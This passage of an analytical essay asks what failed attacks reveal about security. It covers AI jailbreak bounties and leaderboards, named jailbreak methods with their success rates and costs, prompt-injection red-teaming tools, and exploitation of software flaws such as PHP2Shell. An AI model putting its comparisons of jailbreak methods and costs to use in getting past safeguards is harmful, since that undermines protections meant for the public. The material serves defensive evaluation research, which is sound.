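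The 45 modules in the second study may not have included all 29 that survived the first, so these figures don't show exactly how many of the survivors were vulnerable. But the second study's attacks worked on far more modules because the attackers understood how the protection worked, which is the difference between an adaptive attack and a fixed one. The protection was built into the chips, so the defender had committed first and could not easily respond. This case fits the argument for adaptive testing almost exactly, although Target Row Refresh was a deliberate defence rather than an accident of ordinary use.

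### Search problems and structural obstacles

The obstacles that later attacks overcame had made a working attack hard to find but had not ruled one out. A sign that fools a given detector from many distances was possible all along, and so was a pattern of memory reads that evades Target Row Refresh. Hidden gradients had likewise made attacks on image classifiers hard to find without preventing them. Such an obstacle can still be serious, but it weakens as attackers' search methods improve.

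Structural obstacles limit what any attack can achieve. If a model has kept almost no trace of a passage, no search will reveal whether the model was trained on it. If an attacker has a thousandth of the influence on each round of federated learning, a better design may use that influence more efficiently but can't increase it much. In these cases, structural obstacles lasted longer than others.

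It isn't always obvious in advance whether an obstacle is structural or a search problem. The volume of clean training text looked structural because it seemed to set the number of documents an attacker needed, until Souly and colleagues varied the two separately and found that it didn't. Lu and colleagues more or less described a search problem, because they named the changes that made the attack fail, and an attacker could simulate those changes on a computer. If an attacker can reproduce and measure the cause of a failure, a report that identifies that cause more precisely gives the next attacker more help.

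Even a structural obstacle protects only against one goal an attacker might have. If a car remembers the signs it has seen, hiding a real sign from it is harder, but planting a false one is easier. A defender who checks only whether the original attack still fails will miss this second attack, which may do just as much harm.

Structural obstacles also depend on numbers that the defender may change for other reasons. In a federated learning project with ten hospitals instead of a million phones, one compromised hospital is 10% of the participants. A developer who trains on the same records many times, perhaps because good data is scarce, will leave a stronger trace of each record in the model. In either case, the attack could start to work even if the attacker's methods haven't improved.

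On this evidence, the researchers who count only adaptive attacks were right to distrust the early results on stop signs and DDR4 memory. Those who see realistic obstacles as evidence of safety have a good case on membership inference and federated learning, but a weaker one on commercial cars, where nobody has fully explained why the attacks failed. These cases are little help in judging whether attackers adapt only when it pays, because the attackers were researchers, who can benefit from a successful attack even if it would never make a criminal any money.

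### Which failures get a sequel

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often attackers eventually overcome an obstacle. They are well known partly because someone published a follow-up, and teams that fail to overcome an obstacle may publish nothing.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving. A later paper reported similar success with an attack on a car it did not identify. Wang and colleagues then tested that attack along with two others, and it failed on all four of their cars. The earlier result may well have been genuine, since cars differ, but a reader who saw only the successes would not have known how unusual they were. The researchers who ran two earlier tests on commercial cars also told Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack only once.

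If 30 separate teams had each run one of the 30 combinations, two would have had a perfect success rate and 28 would have had nothing that worked. If only the successful teams had published, the literature would have contained two papers, both showing that academic attacks worked every time on a popular car. Because one team ran all 30 and reported them together, readers can see that both successes involved the same car and the same type of sign.

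Publication can also favour failures. Lu and colleagues, Shejwalkar and colleagues, and Duan and colleagues all challenged attacks that many researchers took seriously, so their negative results were surprising enough to publish. Published failures may therefore overstate how often such attacks fail in practice, just as published successes may overstate how often redesigned attacks work.

The bias is hardest to correct when a failed attack has no published follow-up, because readers can't tell whether others tried to get around the obstacle and failed or nobody tried.

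## How much effort a failed attack represents

If nobody has published a way around an obstacle, a defender needs to know how hard people have tried to find one. Testers measure effort in attempts, hours of work or money, and turning any of these into a conclusion about risk takes some arithmetic.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose every attempt on a system has the same chance p of success, whatever happened in the other attempts. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees n failures can't conclude that p is zero, but can reject any value of p that would have made such a long run of failures unlikely. Statisticians often draw the line at 5%, so the highest rate the tester can't reject is the solution to

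(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 300 failures in a row, the success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. The table gives the same calculation for shorter and longer tests.

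| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still allowed | Attacker's chance with 100 attempts at that rate | With 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

These are worst cases. The true rate may be much lower than 3/n, or zero, and nobody can tell which from the failures alone.

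In the worst case, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once depends only on the ratio of their attempts to the tester's. If both make the same number, the chance is 95%. To bring it below 5%, the tester needs about 58 failed attempts for each attempt the attacker will make, or roughly 5,800 for an attacker who makes 100. An automated test can manage that, but writing each attack by hand would be very expensive.

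### When some requests are easier than others

The rule of three assumes a single success rate, but attacks usually work better on some requests than on others. Suppose two chatbots each answer 1% of harmful requests on a single attempt. The first has a 1% chance of answering any request each time someone asks, while the second always answers the same 1% of requests and never answers the rest. If an attacker tries every request 100 times, the first chatbot answers about 63% of them at least once, and the second still answers only 1%.

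A persistent attacker will nearly always get a particular answer out of the first chatbot. Most attackers will never get what they want from the second, but someone whose request is among the vulnerable 1% gets an answer immediately, with no failed attempts for the company to notice.

A test can be very likely to detect one of these weaknesses and unlikely to detect the other. Suppose a tester picks ten requests and tries each of them 30 times. The chance that all 300 attempts fail is 5% for the first chatbot but 90% for the second, because the ten requests probably don't include a vulnerable one. If the tester instead tries 300 different requests once each, the chance is 5% for both.

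Real systems fall somewhere in between. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured an attack called best-of-N, which sends random variations of a request until one works. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, five attempts per request succeeded on 43.5% of 200 harmful requests. If all the requests had been equally hard, each attempt would have had about an 11% chance of success, and 100 attempts would have succeeded on practically every request, after nine tries on average. With up to 100 attempts, the attack actually succeeded on 96% of requests and used 27 attempts on average.

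Applying the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K to an average success rate overstates how quickly repeated attempts succeed. But a tester who stopped after five attempts would have made a much larger error in the other direction, missing more than half of the requests on which the attack could succeed.

### When attempts repeat or build on each other

The rule of three also assumes that attempts are independent, but automated attacks may be too similar to one another for that to hold. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of how to train AI agents to resist prompt injection, compared two automated tools for finding attacks. According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

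The researchers retrained one copy of a small model on each collection. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks already worked on them. The most successful attack hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks and the model trained on the smaller collection in 11.

The researchers think this happened partly because a tool that finds a working trick keeps using it. Both tools include a check meant to force variety, but the checks compare only wording. RL-Hammer's designers had found that the tool could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A difference of eight tasks could be partly luck, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried.

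Those attacks succeeded, but failed attacks can also repeat one another. Suppose a vendor reports 3,000 failures that are 100 rewordings of each of 30 ideas. If rewording makes no difference, the vendor has tested only 30 ideas, and the success rate for a new idea could be nearly 10%. If the 3,000 attempts were independent, the upper limit would be 0.1%.

Counting named techniques isn't enough to measure the effort behind a failed attack. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that works through a list of different strategies with one that uses the same strategy every time but varies the conversation at random. After enough runs, the two had similar success rates. The attempts need to differ in ways that affect the target, which is hard to judge from a list of techniques.

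People learn from their failures, so their later attempts are more likely to work. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its Claude model guarded by classifiers that filter what users send and what the model writes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two.

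If those four successes were equally likely to fall on any day of the week, the chance of all four coming in the last two days was (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. Learning isn't the only explanation for the timing, because the levels took time to work through and Anthropic announced prizes on the third day. Still, a rule-of-three estimate made on the fifth day would have been too optimistic about the sixth.

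Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, offer a way to see whether an attacker is still making progress. They set an automated attacker 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways, and let it try up to ten strategies on each version. For each version they recorded S, the number of the first strategy that worked, or noted that none had worked within the limit. Such records can show the hazard, which is the chance that the next strategy works when all the earlier ones have failed:

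h(s) = P(S = s | S ≥ s)

The hazard, meaning the chance that the next attempt succeeds given that earlier ones failed, stays constant if attempts are independent and tasks are equally hard. It tends to fall if the attacker breaks the easy tasks first, and to rise if the attacker is learning. If it is still rising when a test ends, the failures so far are a poor guide to what another week of work would achieve.

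The final success rate doesn't show how many strategies an attacker had to try. Two systems might each break on half of the tasks within ten strategies, one always at the first strategy and the other always at the tenth. Talokar and colleagues tell them apart by adding up the share of tasks broken so far after each of the ten strategies, which gives 5 for the first system and 0.5 for the second.

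### Giving every attack the same budget

Some attacks fail only because the tester stops early. Zhang and colleagues ran five published attacks that work over several turns of conversation on GPT-5, each under its designers' conditions, with up to 50 exchanges. They then reran each with at most ten exchanges and no fresh starts. Separately, they made the grading stricter by counting a success only when three automated graders agreed. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

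| Attack | Designers' budget and grader | Smaller budget | Stricter grading | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack had the highest success rate under its designers' conditions, and Crescendo had the lowest. With a smaller budget and stricter grading, Crescendo moved up to second place and Chain of Attack failed almost nine times in ten. A company could truthfully report either that Chain of Attack usually works on GPT-5 or that it usually fails.

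He and colleagues found a similar reversal when they gave 11 jailbreak methods the same number of queries to the target. One method, TAP, uses a second language model to refine its attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a success rate of 60.5% after five queries per request, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N. After 100 queries, best-of-N led with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. Best-of-N averaged 81.3% across five target models, higher than six of the seven methods that use a second model. Testers who give crude attacks such as best-of-N only a few attempts will therefore underestimate them.

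### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures effort by the time the Institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. It compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. Finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second. The Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

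One measurement per system is very little evidence, too little to treat "seven hours" as a stable property of the system. If both systems had been equally hard to break and the search times had differed only by luck, with a constant chance of success each minute, one search would have taken at least 40 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. There is still good reason to believe the improvement was real, because several companies had added new layers of protection.

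In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies called hours a "pretty rough metric" and gave examples of how much they vary. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but around 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so a company that reports only its best-defended subject can give a misleading impression of the whole product. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies also warned that attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time defenders improve.

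Anthropic has published much longer tests with many more people. Before the public challenge, it invited outsiders to attack a prototype of its classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying and didn't find one. In the public challenge, participants spent about 3,700 hours across more than 300,000 chats, and found one universal jailbreak and another that Anthropic considered borderline.

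The second result doesn't contradict the first. If a universal jailbreak turns up once in every 3,700 hours on average, a 3,000-hour test will find nothing 44% of the time. The two tests also used different versions of the system, and the prototype was so strict that it refused too many harmless requests. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a success still allowed for a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, so the first test alone didn't show that the system was close to unbreakable.

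Anthropic's later tests covered four versions of the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how often outside attackers found a "high-risk vulnerability", meaning an attack that gets detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions. In the paper's strictest category, an attack must get answers to all eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

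| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Single classifier that sees the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The production version has the lowest rate, but it also had the shortest test. If it were no better than the previous generation, attackers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 12% of the time. Its attackers worked for an estimated 1,736 hours without getting all eight answers. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one successful attack every 580 hours.

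Nobody in the bounty programme for the two-stage version found an attack that answered all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using substantial effort and automated tools. An automated attack later beat classifiers of this kind as well. The 569,000 queries were good evidence about the people who took part, but much weaker evidence about more skilled attackers with better tools.

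### A price for each model

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, expresses effort in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of leading models in June and July 2026. The researchers assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced attacker put together another 500.

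The team counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in any of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area and tested it further only if it worked on at least four. The table shows the results for the newest model from each of four companies.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
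|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The expert's combinations worked 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini, even though the expert hadn't tailored them to either model. Both kinds did best in the same areas. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and didn't find new kinds.

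The dollar figures depend heavily on how they are defined. The $58 is the money spent on Grok divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, gives $24 for Grok on cyberattacks alone. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable. That estimate, which accounts for many of the successes being near-duplicates, is $206 for Grok on cyberattacks.

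When the team found nothing, they used the rule of three to calculate what an attacker would spend on average if the success rate were as high as the test allowed, which gave $14,200. The figure therefore mainly reflects the size of the test. If the team had tried twice as many combinations at the same cost each and again found nothing, the figure would have doubled. Grok and Gemini have the same figure as Claude and GPT for biology, the one area where random search found nothing on any of the four models.

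Timm and colleagues write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. That is too strong, because $14,200 is the average an attacker would spend if the success rate were at its 95% upper limit. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of success within the first $1,420 and a 63% chance within $14,200. The limit also allows for many working attacks. If a thousand random combinations all fail, the success rate could still be 0.3%, which would be 300,000 out of 100 million combinations.

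The automated graders could also have missed some successful attacks. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. With that error rate, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. This is less of a worry for Claude and GPT, because the check found no missed jailbreaks among 200 responses from earlier versions of those models.

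The most important limit is that the team used a fixed attack suite. They left out adaptive attacks because running a search against the live model for every combination would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the suite was deliberately not the hardest possible test.

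Five days after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They don't say how much work it took, so it may well have cost more than $14,200. But it confirms that failing to find a jailbreak didn't mean none existed. The leaderboard is excellent evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to break, since anyone can repeat a success, but only moderate evidence that the other two were hard to break.

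### Hours, queries, dollars and the risk of getting caught

Converting all these measures into money to compare them is misleading, because they limit different attackers. An expert who charges $100 an hour and needs seven hours costs $700, which is more than it took to break Gemini by random search and less than the minimum for Claude. But someone with $700 may not know any expert willing to do the work, and an expert with a free week may not need the money.

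Hours of work by a crowd also differ from the same number of hours by one person. The 3,700 hours in Anthropic's public challenge came from 339 people in a week, or about 11 hours each. One attacker would need nearly two years of full-time work to match that total, and would have only their own ideas to try. But an attacker who succeeds may need far fewer hours than the crowd's total. Anthropic's attackers reported an average of 27 hours to find each of the four attacks that got answers to all eight questions against the previous generation of classifiers.

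Queries to the target are a separate constraint because the company that runs it can limit how many an account sends, look for suspicious patterns and close the account. Queries to a model on the attacker's own computer carry no such risk. He et al. therefore count the two separately and object to methods that combine all the computing into one total. Of the attacks they tested, ReNeLLM succeeded most often and needed only 3.9 queries to the target on average, but it made heavy use of a second model to prepare them. Best-of-N needed 42.5 queries to the target and no second model. An attacker who fears detection would prefer ReNeLLM, and one with very little computing power would prefer best-of-N.

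Detection risk can turn a near-certain success into an unlikely one. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads the company to close the account with probability r. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

p / (p + r − pr)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and the company never closes accounts, a patient attacker is sure to succeed eventually. If each attempt also has a 1% chance of getting the account closed, the attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is 50%. If the chance of closure is 5%, it falls to 17%. An attacker who can open new accounts would then need about six on average, so detection only adds the price of the extra accounts. Extra accounts don't help someone who would lose their job or go to prison after one detected attempt.

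Most of the tests described here left this risk out. Participants in Anthropic's challenge had permission to attack, and the company didn't update its classifiers during the week, although it could do so against real attackers. An automated grader also told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A criminal would have to find out by following the instructions, which could take much longer than getting them. In these respects, the 3,700 hours probably understate the effort a real attacker would need.

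### Finding an attack and using it again

All these figures measure the effort needed to find an attack. Once someone has a universal jailbreak, using it on another request may take a single message. In the break-even condition, finding it is part of the fixed cost F, and each later use counts only toward the much smaller cost per target.

The Institute's comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours mixes the effort of applying an existing attack with the effort of inventing one. For the first system, the expert found and applied a public attack that someone else had invented. For the second, the expert had to develop a new one. If that attack became public and the company didn't fix the weakness, the next person might need only 10 minutes for the second system too.

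The effort an attacker spends per use depends on how long the attack keeps working. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours to find. If the company blocks it after ten uses, the attacker has spent ten hours per use, but after 1,000 uses that falls to six minutes. Defenders can therefore increase the effort per use by blocking attacks quickly, even if they don't make them harder to find.

A company has to hear about an attack before it can fix the weakness behind it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that researchers often have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the maker of Grok and received only an automated reply. Companies also can't fix models whose parameters they have published, since anyone can keep running the old copy.

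A reused attack may also produce worse answers than the unprotected model would. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of disguising requests and responses on difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker who can't tell which answers are right might have to check each of them, which adds work to every use. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, so defenders shouldn't rely on it.

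## Whether attackers outside the laboratory adapt

The people in those tests had agreed to keep attacking one system, but a criminal whose attack fails can revise it, buy a different one, try another victim or give up. Security companies have recorded millions of real attacks, mostly on ordinary software, which give some idea of what attackers do and how soon.

### How long attackers keep an exploit

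An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to break into a computer. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) studied how long attackers keep using one exploit before they replace it. Earlier research had found that attackers on the web used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws then listed in public databases, although defenders usually assume that attackers will use any flaw they can.

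Their explanation resembles the break-even condition. An exploit is expensive to build and very cheap to keep running, but it works on fewer computers as owners install fixes. An attacker who dislikes unnecessary work will put off building the next one. In simplified notation, the attacker waits if

C / (rN) > wΔ

C is the cost of the new exploit, N is the number of potential targets, and r is the revenue from each computer the attacker breaks into. Δ is the share of targets that the new exploit would reach but the old one wouldn't. The weight w is less than 1 and shrinks as owners install fixes faster, because the attacker then has less time to earn money from the new exploit.

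In an invented example, a new exploit costs $50,000, there are a million targets worth $1 each, and w is one half. The left side is 0.05, so the attacker waits unless at least 10% of all targets are vulnerable to the new exploit but not the old one. A second flaw in the same version of a program usually adds no targets, because the first exploit already works on everyone who runs that version. Allodi and colleagues therefore predicted that criminals who attack people in bulk would use only one exploit per software version.

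They tested this on records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers and up to three years of attacks on each. They paired earlier attacks with later ones and noted the number of days between them and whether both used the same flaw. For example, one computer in Switzerland was attacked through a flaw catalogued in 2003 and, 616 days later, through one catalogued in 2009. The full analysis used 2.3 million observations.

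Until about 800 days after the first attack, a computer was more likely to face the same exploit again than a new one. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

Attackers often used two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, which seemed to contradict the prediction. Allodi and colleagues traced this to a single pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The published code for one exploit was mostly a rearrangement of the code for the other, with the variables renamed, so the second exploit took attackers almost no extra work.

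Most of the attackers in this study kept their old exploit because it still worked on plenty of computers, so the study does not show that a blocked attacker will do nothing for two years. If an update stopped the old exploit everywhere, every computer the new exploit could reach would count towards Δ, and the attacker in the example would start work at once as long as the new exploit reached more than 10% of the targets. Allodi and Massacci (2015) support this reading in an earlier version of the study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*. They found that the arrival of new exploits depended on how often the software was updated, not on how much time had passed.

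The study has other limits. Allodi and colleagues couldn't tell which attacks came from the same person, so they inferred attackers' decisions from what happened to victims. They acknowledge that the delay might instead reflect a shortage of people able to write exploits, or difficulty finding suppliers. Symantec could record only attacks that its products recognised, so a new exploit might have been in use for some time before it appeared in the data. The model accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers each pair of attacks reached.

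The data date from 2013, and the theory covers only bulk attacks. Allodi and colleagues contrast bulk attackers with criminals targeting chip-and-PIN cards, who quickly update their small set of exploits.

### Cheap changes come first

Even attackers who keep the same exploit for years constantly change other parts of the attack. Antivirus programs recognise malware partly by its appearance, so criminals disguise the code to look new. Allodi and colleagues cite research showing that software can do this in minutes. Criminals also register new web addresses when defenders block the old ones. The makers of the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined had likewise made small changes to decades-old tricks.

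Attackers can sometimes buy a replacement instead of building one. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, a 2017 study of a criminal market, counted 83 exploits on sale, 55 of them new to the market. Half of the new ones appeared within 175 days of an earlier exploit for the same software, and a quarter within 62 days. Prices ran from $150 to $8,000. Most exploits went on sale about four months after the flaw became public.

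Sellers offered new exploits much more often than attackers who operate at scale adopted them. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reports that exploit kits, the ready-made packages behind millions of attacks, typically contained only three or four exploits. This suggests that the delay of roughly two years depended more on attackers' needs than on the supply of exploits. The market figures come from only 55 exploits, but they give defenders little reason to expect two years without new attacks after blocking one.

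How long an obstacle lasts should therefore depend on which part of the attack it stops. If the company with the email assistant blocks messages that contain a particular hidden instruction, the attacker only has to reword it, which takes about as little effort as disguising malware. Attackers are likely to do this within hours. If the company stops the assistant from sending messages at all, attackers have to find another way to get the invoices out, and they may never try.

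### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 that went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to help build working exploits. On 21 October, PHP's maintainers released fixes for two of the flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, which could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in.

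Attackers started trying to exploit PHP2Shell at once, and a few had started earlier. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 October that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had worked.

A day later, Greig (2026) explained why in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. Most attackers were using exploit code from the internet that worked only under laboratory conditions. On real servers, address space layout randomisation interfered with this code. Herley had recommended this defence because it makes attackers do extra work for each target. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Greig that the defence wasn't a significant barrier to breaking into a single server but did hinder attacks on large numbers of them.

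The randomisation was already a weaker obstacle than it looked. The security company VulnCheck told Greig that it had privately developed a way past it, though this had been "far from trivial". Others were scanning the internet for vulnerable servers, which would give them a list of targets when a better exploit appeared. On 22 October, about 41 million internet-facing PHP services were running affected versions and about a million were running fixed ones.

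By 26 October, with several days of data, CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) had counted 1,187 internet addresses that had sent attacks, and the number of new ones had levelled off at about 130 a day. No public exploit worked reliably on a standard PHP setup, and there was no sign of mass exploitation. Around the same time, the security commentator Adrian Sanabria wrote that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but that he had seen no evidence of a breach at a real organisation.

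Attackers had already broken into real organisations. On 29 October, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) described a campaign uncovered by the Israeli security company Dream. A suspected Chinese group had compromised 24 firewalls, devices that control traffic into a network, mostly on 23 and 24 October. Another company, GreyNoise, had counted at least six successful uses of the flaws. CrowdSec was right that there was no mass exploitation, but these attacks show that the flaws could be exploited.

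The group had built its own exploit for one type of firewall and combined it with a Linux flaw to take full control. It began with a list of about 19,000 firewalls and got version information from about 5,000. It then narrowed these to the 240 that were in four countries and ran suitable software. About one in ten attacks on those firewalls succeeded.

The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that 25 machines were compromised and that these firewalls had a high memory limit, which made the attack possible. Fadilpašić's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) adds that the firewalls appear to have been running outdated software. The group didn't need an exploit that worked on ordinary websites, because it had found devices on which the obstacle was weaker.

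On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attackers only installed a web shell, a small hidden program that would let them back in later. The other two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and the group then put much more effort into attacking that organisation. Herley had argued that attackers struggle to pick out valuable victims in advance. This group didn't have to, because it could break into the firewalls first and then see who owned them.

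At least two things may explain why a much larger wave of attacks didn't follow in October. The flaws were hard to exploit, and the maintainers had spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest web hosts before the public announcement. Whittaker thinks both helped, and their effects are hard to separate. If the early fixes prevented most of the attacks, we can't infer much from the lack of mass attacks about how well the randomisation would protect an unpatched server.

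On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported a new flaw that reopened the same route of attack in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The firewall breaches are a good reason to think the warnings were justified, even though the worst predictions for October didn't come true.

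### When the exploit is easy

Attackers moved much faster on other recent flaws that were easier to exploit. On 3 December 2025, researchers announced a flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, says an exploit was almost 100% reliable on standard settings. Nobody reported an attack on the first day, but Unit 42 later saw attackers active on servers they had broken into.

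In March 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in the online shop software Magento within hours of its publication, according to MacDonald's *Magento PolyShell*. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* describes attacks on WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The attacks used two flaws, published in July 2026, that worked on a standard installation.

These are prominent cases, so they don't show how quickly attackers start exploiting a typical flaw. But they make it less likely that attackers left most PHP servers alone for lack of interest. The same kinds of criminals wanted the same kinds of servers, and in October they made millions of attempts. The difficulty of the exploit probably protected many websites, at least for a while.

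### What a lack of attacks shows

When nobody has reported an attack, defenders also need to know whether anyone would have noticed one. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) recorded PHP attacks on decoys that logged attempts but could not be broken into. The decoys showed who was trying and with what tools, but they could not detect whether an exploit worked, so their lack of successful break-ins is not evidence of safety.

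Sensors spread across the internet are much better at detecting mass attacks than attacks on a few chosen victims. To use invented figures, suppose a defender thinks there is a 50% chance that mass exploitation is under way, and that sensors would detect it 95% of the time. If the sensors report nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If the defender instead gives a 50% chance to a campaign against a few dozen firewalls, which the sensors would detect only 5% of the time, the same lack of reports lowers the chance to about 49%. The reports of 26 October could therefore be reassuring about mass exploitation but nearly worthless as evidence about a targeted campaign.

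Some attackers also try to avoid detection. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes a second campaign, linked to North Korea by the security company CYFIRMA. The attackers slowly scanned 216 selected targets from 21 compromised computers and stopped using any computer at the first sign that someone was blocking it. An alarm that goes off only after many requests would probably have missed them. MacDonald's *Field Notes* describes 17 days of quiet probing in 2026 before the public disclosure of a flaw in cPanel, a tool for managing web servers.

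Reports of successful attacks can be wrong too. The security company Sophos withdrew a report that attackers had exploited the PHP flaws. Unit 42 withdrew one linking the flaws to a break-in at a European government agency, because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in. Defenders who still count withdrawn reports will overestimate the danger, though relying on OffSeq's decoys would lead them to underestimate it.

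A quiet period may also come before a larger attack. *Joint Hacking and Latent Hazard Rate Estimation* (2016) compared two statistical models of the risk to websites, using data that included attacks on WordPress 3.5.1. In early 2013, attackers compromised a few sites, apparently as a test, and then did nothing for several weeks. One model's estimate of the risk fell to zero during the lull, just before a far larger campaign began. The other model's estimate could not fall once attackers had shown that the exploit worked. It avoided the first model's mistake, but such a model will eventually overestimate the risk, because attackers tend to ignore the remaining vulnerable sites after a few campaigns.

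### Cheaper routes and weaker targets

Attackers may leave a flaw alone because an older one still works. From August to October 2025, GreyNoise saw a rise in attacks on PHP websites by criminals who wanted to generate cryptocurrency on other people's servers. One of the three flaws used in the largest campaigns had been catalogued in 2012. State-linked hackers also use old flaws. *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, CISA, NSA, NCSC-UK and agencies in five other countries, lists eight flaws that such hackers were exploiting. The oldest was catalogued in 2014 and the newest in 2023.

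A lack of attacks on a harder flaw is weak evidence of what attackers will do once the easier one is gone, as with the PINs on European chip cards. A company that closes the easy routes into its network should therefore reassess any threat it ranked low because attackers weren't using it.

Attackers can also keep their method and change their victims, which criminologists call displacement. British card criminals did something similar when they moved to cash machines abroad, and the group that attacked the firewalls chose devices its exploit would work on. In both cases the obstacle protected those who had it, but others were attacked instead.

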